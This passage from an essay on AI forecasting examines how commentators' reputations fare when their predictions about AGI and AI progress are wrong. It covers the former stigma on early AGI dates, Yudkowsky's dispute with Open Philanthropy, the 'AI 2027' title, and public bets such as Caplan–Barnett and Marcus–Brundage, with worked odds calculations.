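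The subscriber figure dates from October 2025, before his deadline for the bubble had passed and before Piper and Luu published their criticism. It suggests that people kept subscribing while AI improved, but it can't show how they reacted to the audits. As with Marcus's audience, some may have joined because AI was in the news more. Others may want the "great comeuppance" for the industry that WIRED's profile says he promises. When *On the Media* asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." Readers who subscribe for that conviction are unlikely to cancel over Gemini's user numbers.

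Zalewski argues that firm positions attract followers, and that the attention then makes those positions firmer. Eventually, he says, the opinion becomes "an identity, a personal brand", and the person who holds it can no longer change it. The same would apply to someone known for promising AGI next year.

Writers can also win readers without taking a firm position. Luu's example is Simon Willison, who writes about AI for programmers in a measured style. Luu guesses that Willison has more readers than Zitron among programmers and other serious users of AI. Those readers can try the tools themselves, so they may care more about accurate descriptions.

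Zitron is also only one commentator, and people audited him because he was already popular, as with Luu's futurists. A fair comparison would need a comparable optimist, a newsletter writer with no company or scientific prize who told eager subscribers that AGI would arrive by 2025. If those subscribers stayed too, Zitron's popularity would suggest that audiences forgive their own side, not that they are especially lenient toward skeptics.

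## The stigma of forecasting human-level AI soon

In the 2000s and early 2010s, a researcher who said that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades risked looking like a crank. Researchers faced this stigma for holding the view, whether or not their forecasts proved wrong, but it can still distort today's comparisons of skeptics and optimists. If ridicule kept cautious researchers from publishing early dates, those who did publish them were unusually bold or secure, and their experience is a poor guide to how much a wrong forecast would have hurt anyone else's reputation.

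### "Completely bonkers"

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on this forecast more than two decades earlier, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had never changed it. Most AI researchers dismissed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, "thought I was pretty crazy", Legg said. He often raised AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because a lot of people found such talk "completely bonkers".

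Hassabis recalled a similar reception in a conversation McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. When he told venture capitalists that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, they "were quite confused". He told Fortune that nobody was talking about AI at the time. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis stepping on stage at a conference in August 2010 to discuss "different approaches to building", then stalling before he said "AGI".

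These stories are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Founders of successful companies like to recall that nobody believed in them. Hodson could only guess why Hassabis stalled, and Hassabis may just have been nervous. A plan with no product could also confuse an investor who had nothing against AGI. Legg's account is stronger, because he named two famous scientists who could have contradicted him.

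DeepMind also found money fairly quickly. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to that conference, the Singularity Summit, because he wanted one minute with its funder, Peter Thiel. Hodson describes Thiel as even more fervent about AGI than Hassabis. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. When Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, the early investors made a 5,000% return. A founder whom most investors scorn can survive with one rich believer's backing, but one supporter isn't enough for a young academic who has to satisfy a hiring committee.

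Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, and Legg said that neither of them still thought his forecast was crazy. His reputation has therefore recovered before his deadline, though he could still be wrong. At the end of 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had clearly built one by the end of 2019, but people seldom criticize him for it.

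### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known put-down of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a shorter version from March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." That month, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, about a decade earlier than experts had predicted.

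Ng did give a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Large language models have since become good translators while still needing vastly more text than a person does, so the difference was real but a smaller obstacle than Ng supposed.

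He was careful about dates. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, he didn't answer directly. He said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, then added "I don't know". Like Matthews's article of the same year, his remark was mainly about priorities, but it also made the worry sound silly in a way that a plain statement of doubt would not have.

*AGI skepticism*, an encyclopedia entry on the website LessWrong, includes two kinds of skepticism about near-term AGI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought life and intelligence were too complex for AGI to arrive in the next couple of centuries, a claim that researchers can dispute. Other critics said that forecasts of AGI in the near future belonged to religion rather than science or engineering. This is closer to a stigma because it treats the forecaster as a believer whose evidence hardly needs an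 answer.

### What researchers said in private

Anecdotes can't show how common the stigma was. If many researchers expected human-level AI fairly soon but kept quiet, their private forecasts should have been earlier than their public ones.

Some private forecasts were certainly much earlier than Ng's hundreds of years. In a 2014 survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. A 2017 paper for Finland's foreign ministry cited the result but warned that the sample was small and possibly unrepresentative. In the same year, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied dangers to humanity's survival, plotted their own probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's. One of them later posted the eight median dates:

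2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054, 2079

The middle of these is 2034. But the Institute was one of the few places where nobody thought it odd to discuss AGI, so its staff had less reason than most to hide their views.

AI Impacts found that the dates in public statements were earlier than those in surveys, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ridicule had made people give later dates in public. Perhaps the stigma was weak, or perhaps it mainly kept people who feared ridicule from speaking, while those who didn't care named early dates.

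Some people also kept quiet for reasons other than embarrassment. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a reader recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to the funder Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take early dates for AGI seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important enough to start working on, but not that it was dangerous. An outsider couldn't have known whether they kept quiet for this reason or because they feared ridicule.

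### The quarrel over Open Philanthropy

That reader was commenting on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for many years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of preferring respectable forecasts to accurate ones. He said that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had predicted AGI too late and underestimated its danger. He also said that these beliefs had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He asked anyone with contrary evidence to produce it.

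His main example was a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI by comparing the training to biological processes, such as a human lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050. She counted an AI as transformative only if it could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year.

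Yudkowsky had told Cotra that neither of them knew when AGI would come, that her premises were clearly false, and that her dates were, if anything, too late. He doesn't think Open Philanthropy is excused by having also published a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compares that estimate to an announcement on a sinking ship. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and just as people begin to listen, someone in an expensive suit stands up and says there is a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week.

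Several replies dispute that forecasts of late AGI determined how the money was spent. One person who knew the staff says that most of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety went to work on scenarios where AGI came earlier and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky alleged, because many of the staff thought they could do more good there. Yudkowsky answered that a funder who tells researchers that AGI is probably far off, but pays them "just in case", will get papers that do more harm than good.

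The Oxford part of Yudkowsky's charge looks weakest. The person who ran the 2017 exercise replied that its results had held up well and contradicted him. In another reply, a commenter recalled that Toby Ord, a prominent Oxford philosopher in the movement, had a median forecast in 2017 of AGI in 15 years, or about 2032. The commenter also described Open Philanthropy's advisers and associates as generally expecting AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

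Two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy released a report by Tom Davidson that supported earlier dates for human-level AI. An engineer on the project says that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering reviewers and checking the results. This account weighs against the suspicion a cynic might have, that Open Philanthropy waited until such views were respectable. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy employee who posts as lukeprog responds to a related suspicion, that effective altruists soften their warnings about extinction for "polite company". He says his own view has been close to the starker version since 2010.

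These replies seriously weaken the claim that nobody with influence over the money believed in early dates, but they do less to answer the complaint about publicity. Yudkowsky had said in advance that private discussion wouldn't count, and he wanted evidence that the funder had staked its reputation on an early date before ChatGPT was released. The funder's associates may well have expected AGI in the 2030s while its best-known forecast was 2050. One would expect this gap if people were comfortable holding an early date but found it harder to publish one, but also if a careful report takes more than a year to review.

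### Social pressure or honest error

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a joke of giving in to social pressure. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, explains how he reached his 2% estimate for a certain kind of AI catastrophe. His friends who worried about AI would consider about 50% sane, and his other friends would say about 0.1%, so he took the geometric mean:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%

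He wrote that this ensured both camps "would sneer at me equally". A forecaster who really did this would probably not publish the formula, and might not notice doing it, so other people have to look for indirect signs.

One sign is how much freedom the forecaster had. Cotra's date depended heavily on how fast algorithms improve, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that training a transformative AI takes ten million times as much effective computation as anyone could afford in 2020. The wait then depends on annual growth:

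Doubling every year: log(10,000,000) ÷ log(2) ≈ 23 years, or 2043

Quadrupling every year: log(10,000,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 12 years, or 2032

A forecaster who wanted a respectable date for human-level AI could get one by assuming slower algorithmic progress. One critic suspects that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. A defender replies that she had little choice, because only one study of that rate existed when she wrote. The critic points out that Cotra later listed about five changes that brought her date forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had some freedom in choosing her assumptions, but this doesn't show that she used it to reach a respectable date.

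The direction of later revisions can also be informative. Forecasters who use their evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move on average. If someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance, and next year's news will change this to either 50% or 20%, the two possibilities have to balance:

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 30%

Someone who expects to forecast 50% later should forecast 50% today. A long series of revisions in one direction, always toward prevailing opinion, would therefore be suspicious. Cotra's revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events. But she made it before ChatGPT, which caused the largest change in opinion, so she wasn't simply copying others.

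Superforecasters had no reason to please Open Philanthropy, so their predictions offer a further check. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, in 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's report predicted that someone would spend $1 billion on a single run in 2025, more than three times the superforecasters' figure for 2050. If they had been deferring to Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted higher spending. The simpler explanation is that nearly everybody underestimated how fast AI would grow.

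Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks institutions can signal which criticism they want to hear, and he says that when Open Philanthropy held a contest to change its views, it gave all the prize money to people arguing for later dates and less danger. If he describes the contest correctly, it is better evidence of social pressure than Cotra's date, because Open Philanthropy paid people who erred in one direction. But the judges may have found those entries more convincing.

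Yudkowsky was also only somewhat ahead of his opponents on the one question that people can already score. Before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, he had put the chance at 16%, and Paul Christiano, who was close to Open Philanthropy, had put it at 8%. Both thought the event unlikely, and their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85 (lower is better).

### When the early date may be the wrong one

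Some of Yudkowsky's critics think that his dates may prove less accurate than Cotra's. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. One critic generously reads this as a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone, and guesses that Cotra's 2020 estimate for an AI able to do that would have been about 2056. Cotra's date will be the closer one if such an AI arrives after 2042, the midpoint between the two.

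Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" is better than many wrong statements. The critic answered that someone who calls Cotra's 2050 median foolish has implied a date of his own, and that it would be unfair to blame only Cotra, who wrote hers down. Yudkowsky, who argues for early dates, thus gets the same advantage as skeptics who forecast stagnation without giving a date. Cotra's long report gives a number, so people can measure her error to the year.

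The critic also thinks Cotra deserves credit for resisting forecasts that may prove much too early. Anthropic has officially predicted something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In late 2026 it was still too early to score these forecasts. If they turn out to be wrong, Cotra's date may seem less like a concession to respectability than it did when Yudkowsky posted.

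### The title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, was riskier to publish than Cotra's forecast, because anyone who remembers its title knows when to check it. Yudkowsky wrote that when he saw the title he shook his head at people "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, and at the expense of others who were trying to cooperate. His complaint is striking because he thinks Cotra's dates were too late. He said he had long told people to stop trading dates for AGI like astrological signs.

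A member of the team was surprised, because they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. One alternative was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a well-received post called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and wanted to continue the series. Defenders of the title said that no other title would have attracted as much attention, and that people who believe AGI is near should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them if it doesn't come.

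The team also says that it never confidently predicted AGI in 2027. It considered 2027 a plausible year and roughly the most likely one, and said so on the website. The most likely single year can be well before the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. An invented forecast shows how:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 13% | 21% |
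| 2028 | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| Later, with no year above 5% | 49% | 100% |

In this forecast, the most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 79% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. Someone with these beliefs who writes a scenario called "AI 2027" should expect about an 80% chance of looking wrong. Legg's forecast also put the most likely year before the average. At the end of 2011, he named 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

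The distinction is sound, but few people who see a title will read the probabilities behind it. The team chose a title that drew attention by looking like a prediction, so it can't reasonably complain if people treat it as one. How harshly they judge it may depend on AI's general progress. One reader, who thought the dates too aggressive, told the team not to worry. He said nobody will hold the title against them if, at the end of 2027, nobody still thinks AI is on course to be a "normal technology", and that if people do still think so, calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

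This prediction about reputation can be tested. If he is right, audiences will judge the team by whether it got the direction of AI progress right and forgive an error of a few years, as Kurzweil's admirers do. If Yudkowsky is right, opponents will repeat the title whenever anyone warns about AI, and people who never endorsed the date will lose credibility too. The milder and harsher criticisms by Naam and Marcus came before the deadline, so they don't show which view is correct.

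Leopold Aschenbrenner has less to lose if the same deadline passes without AGI. He founded a large investment fund after forecasting AGI by 2027, and investors gave him money to manage despite an early date that might once have made them doubt his judgment. They can also profit without AGI, since spending on AI infrastructure was on course to beat his projection. Clients who made money from that boom would have little reason to leave just because AGI had not arrived. One of Yudkowsky's critics says that Open Philanthropy's advisers had a similar experience, earning outsized returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected.

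### From crank to salesman

The old stigma has plainly gone inside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sixteen years after he paused before saying "AGI", Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his view that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and describes a new urgency in how some AI leaders talk. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were openly discussing how much of their own research AI could do.

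The stigma persists in a different form among academics and critics of the industry. Julian Togelius, a computer science professor, calls AGI a convenient fiction in NYU's *AGI's ETA*. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because AGI's vague definition and moving dates make the belief impossible to debunk. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the same complaint as Marcus, that people who fear AGI have helped to speed up the industry.

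In 2010, people who forecast that AGI would arrive soon seemed naive. Now critics are more likely to accuse them, as Todd's readers accused him, of helping rich companies, which they could be doing even if they are right about the date.

It is less clear whether the stigma has moved to economics. Many economists doubt that AI will soon transform growth, as Matthews still does, but people can doubt a forecast without thinking less of the forecaster. Evidence of a stigma would need to show that economists who forecast explosive growth lose posts, publications or the respect of colleagues.

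Some people think that skeptics are now worse off than those who forecast AGI soon. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* is a post on a forum for effective altruists, a community in which belief in AGI is common. A skeptic replied that growing revenue is compatible with an investment bubble or with useful but narrow products, and that only a small minority of professional investors and analysts expect AGI soon. If that is right, a skeptic who feels isolated on the forum would still be in the majority among those professionals.

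Doubters are most likely to be penalized where believers do the hiring. Legg said that being comfortable with ideas beyond the current state of the art was an important quality in an applicant. Somebody who laughed at AGI in a DeepMind interview may therefore have hurt their chances, even in the years when most of the field laughed at it too. Yet DeepMind didn't require belief. By 2023 its internal group for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, and roughly three-quarters of the staff didn't belong to it.

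## Bets, prediction markets and public scores

Some people want AI forecasters to bet, trade in prediction markets or keep public scores, so that mistakes carry a definite penalty. A lost bet costs the same whether the loser expected too much progress or too little. Readers of deBoer's newsletter disagree about whether such penalties are needed. One called a bet "a tax on bullshit", while another wrote, "That's what reputation is for, though." A third asked how long a prominent pundit would have to be wildly wrong before losing credibility, and someone replied with the infinity symbol.

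### What the odds reveal

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that AI would soon make the American economy grow explosively. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. It would then collect $240,000, but otherwise it pays $60,000. If p is the chance of such growth, MacAskill's side breaks even when:

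p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000, so p = 60 ÷ 300 = 20%

MacAskill's side should accept the bet if they think the chance is higher than 20%, and Moll's side should accept if they think it is lower, so the bet doesn't imply that anyone thinks the chance is exactly 20%. MacAskill would take the bet whether he thought the chance was 21% or 90%.

In May 2025 two men published their private estimates along with their odds. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, bet the trader Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The odds imply a probability of about 17%, but according to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen put the chance at roughly 25% and Abramovitch at about 4%. Each expected a profit:

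Ellen: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Abramovitch: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Ellen lowered his estimate to one in eight as AI revenue grew, and by early 2026 Abramovitch was asking for his money. But the criteria in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* were extreme, requiring at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data center revenue at Nvidia. Share prices could have collapsed without meeting any of these conditions. Ellen still considered a crash likely, which was reasonable even if he lost the bet.

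The size of a stake is an even weaker sign of confidence than the odds. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for gamblers, someone with a probability p of winning at even odds should stake a share of 2p − 1 of their money. Someone who is 75% sure should stake half. A person with $500,000 who stakes $500 would, by this rule, be 50.05% sure. Nearly all public bets are far too small to infer confidence this way.

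Reputation can also matter more than the money. Suppose a columnist considers a $500 bet at even odds and thinks that losing would also do $5,000 worth of damage to her reputation. She needs this chance of winning to break even:

$5,500 ÷ ($5,500 + $500) ≈ 92%

A well-known expert may have so much reputation to lose that she should refuse a public bet even if she is 90% sure of winning. An unknown blogger who expects $1,000 worth of publicity from the same bet should accept it even if he is certain to lose, provided the stake is smaller than that. In a comment on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter, a reader argued that prestige nearly always outweighs the money in public bets. The reader gave the example of Paul Ehrlich, who had already lost a bet to the economist Julian Simon, and argued that a second loss would have hurt Ehrlich less than a first would have hurt Simon.

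### Bryan Caplan's midterms

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm, and it earned a D. He then announced a bet in *AI Bet!* with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five, and loses $500 if it doesn't. Barnett paid in advance in January 2023, and can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or grade is unfair.

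Caplan was doubtful because, he said, at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. A reader warned him that anyone who always applies this base rate will miss every important technology until it is too obvious to ignore. Alexander's complaint about the rock is much the same.

About three months later GPT-4 took the exam on which ChatGPT had earned the D. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reported a score of 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five is:

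(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ = 7 ÷ 64 ≈ 11%

So by his own expectations, Caplan had a good bet. Barnett's chance was somewhat better than if the exams were independent, since one AI takes all six. After the A, Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck and noted that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. When GPT-4 also got an A on a new midterm, Caplan compared himself in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* to doubting Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only after touching Jesus's wounds.

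Caplan's change of mind made the news. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) presented him as a man with a perfect record who had met his match. But people who expect rapid AI progress kept betting with him. Barnett made a second wager with him, on explosive growth in the world economy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, bet $1,000 against $5,000 that by 2044 world output would reach four times its 2024 level or fall to half of it. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan himself decides who has won. Karnofsky probably wouldn't have agreed to this if the exam bet had made him doubt Caplan's honesty. Caplan seems to have lost some of his reputation for being right but kept his reputation for fairness.

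Caplan's perfect record may never have meant much. One reader asked him whether he chose bets he was very likely to win, and whether he would take one he had an 80% chance of winning. Someone who makes 20 independent bets has a 36% chance of winning them all if the chance of winning each is 95%, but only about a 1% chance if it is 80%. A long streak can therefore show that someone is good at finding overconfident opponents, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast on hard questions.

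Losing a bet can be unpleasant even when no career is at risk. Caplan (2016) discussed a bet about unemployment that he had won against the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen disliked that the ending became about the two men's relative status. One reader agreed that Caplan had gloated, but thought Cowen's complaint would have carried more weight if he had made it before he lost.

### Why skeptics lose first

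Other people who lost bets on AI had also underestimated its progress. In 2022 Barnett and a partner bet on longer AI timelines. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The list included a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes. Barnett conceded in 2023, more than two years before the deadline, because he thought he would probably lose, and he paid. Readers praised him for following up and for explaining what had been wrong with his criteria. Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his warnings about AI, bet against AlphaGo in its 2016 match with Lee Sedol. He volunteered this in a comment on a post by Caplan (2017), adding that he had lost another bet of several thousand dollars that year.

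These cases don't show that skeptics make worse bets. If two people bet on whether AI will do something by a deadline, the optimist wins as soon as AI does it, but the skeptic can't win until the deadline passes. Suppose there are ten such bets with ten-year deadlines, and each event has an even chance of happening, with the possible dates spread evenly over the ten years. After five years, two or three skeptics would have lost and no optimists would have, although the two sides would do equally well in the end. Likewise, MacAskill wins his bet as soon as growth is fast enough, while Moll has to wait until early 2034.

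Optimists who set short deadlines can be proved wrong sooner. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his system would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as matching his own competence at proving theorems in a proof assistant. The list marks the forecast as false.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is the best-known wager between an AI skeptic and an optimist. Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI two months before they published the terms on 30 December 2024. He wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, according to Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They sorted the tasks by difficulty:

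| Human equivalent | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most gifted people | Write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; translate published proofs into a form that software can check |

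If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. For Brundage to break even:

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000, so p = 20 ÷ 22 ≈ 91%

Marcus should accept the bet as long as he thinks Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, so his acceptance reveals almost nothing about how likely he thinks Brundage is to win. They warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

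The financial incentive is weaker still because, according to a footnote, both men promise to give away their full amounts whoever wins. The result affects only who chooses the charities, so the men are mostly risking their reputations.

Brundage took on a very hard task. Even if AI does everything in the first two rows, he needs two of the four in the last. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, far below the 91% he needed. Suppose that seven tasks, including the proofs, were certain to fall. He would then need only one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. If those three were independent and equally likely, a 17% chance of at least one would mean about 6% each:

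1 − (1 − 0.06)³ ≈ 17%

At the end of 2025, Marcus counted at most four of the ten tasks as completed, and possibly none. AI results since then on unfamiliar games and in mathematics are relevant to at least two of the tasks. The judges, whom both men must approve, can take months after the deadline to decide. They can also count a task as completed if nobody has attempted it but they think a modest effort would have succeeded.

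If Brundage loses narrowly, AI may have learned to write reliable legal briefs and large programs but not great novels. Marcus would then win a bet about AI's limits, but the world would have changed more than many of his readers expected, so both men could cite the outcome in support of their views.

### deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

Freddie deBoer was frustrated that people with large audiences accepted wild predictions about AI. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), he challenged Alexander, who had put his name to *AI 2027*, to bet $5,000 on whether the American economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029.

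Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win. They include:

- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- Inflation-adjusted output is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level.
- Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35%.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

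Alexander declined the date but offered the same bet for 2036. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him as putting his median for AGI in the early 2030s, with a few more years before such large economic effects. They never agreed on terms, and deBoer took the reply as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) quotes deBoer as saying, "I'm just never sure how seriously these AI people take it."

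The charge is unfair to Alexander, at least on his later account. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, defining it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also took ten years as a naive estimate of how long AI would need to spread through the economy. Someone with those beliefs should expect deBoer to win a bet that ends in 2029. The charge fits Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft much better. He had just predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, but deBoer didn't challenge him.

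The conditions were also an awkward test. Later that month, traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. One objected that 17% unemployment would be a catastrophe but still count as "normal". Others thought he might lose on a technicality, because the category for interpreters and translators could shrink by half while the rest of the economy barely changed. In a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*, a writer who appears to be deBoer explained that he had to set wide limits so that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't make him lose the bet.

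A second market priced the conditions separately. A trader on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* put most of them at around 90%, while the one about occupations stood at 71%. If they were independent, deBoer's chance of meeting all 17 would be:

0.90¹⁶ × 0.71 ≈ 13%

The 61% figure makes sense only if the conditions tend to hold or fail together. An upheaval big enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably break several of the other conditions too.

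The economist Arnold Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expects many or all of deBoer's limits to be exceeded within six to eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could collect $5,000 in 2029 for a view of AI that looks badly mistaken by 2034.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Forecasters can also score their own predictions, as Rodney Brooks does. Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and has founded several robotics companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On 1 January 2018, he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh annual review of them. He is the clearest counterexample to the idea that skeptics avoid giving dates.

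In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports his successes but also includes one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him. An unsigned blog post, *The Overestimate*, claims that even his pessimistic dates proved too early. If so, some of his errors were in the same direction as the optimists' but smaller, and people are unlikely to mock a skeptic for being too optimistic.

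Brooks stopped updating his long tables in 2026 because, as he explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, few dated events remained and technology had gone in directions nobody expected. He will keep reviewing the same fields every January, along with five newer predictions that run to 2036. The newer predictions are harder to score. For example, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed or fail, but he doesn't say which outcome he expects.

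Brooks's scorecard has brought him admirers. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, published in the Los Angeles Times a week after the 2026 edition, Hiltzik (2026) told readers to be thankful for him. Hiltzik was praising Brooks for deflating exaggerated claims, so the column doesn't show how readers would have treated an optimist who kept equally careful records.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its accuracy therefore depends on what a partial hit is worth:

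| | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 predictions | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 10 made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The range for 2025 is so wide that a friendly reader and a hostile one could agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts. The predictions also have no probabilities attached, so the hit rate is hard to judge. A rate of 48% would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

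Up to the 2024 edition, the forecasts about companies' products and behavior did best, at 75% with half credit. Those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. Many misses were right about the direction but early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of export controls. Other forecasts missed because they underestimated enthusiasm, such as one that investment in humanoid robots would fade because the products didn't sell.

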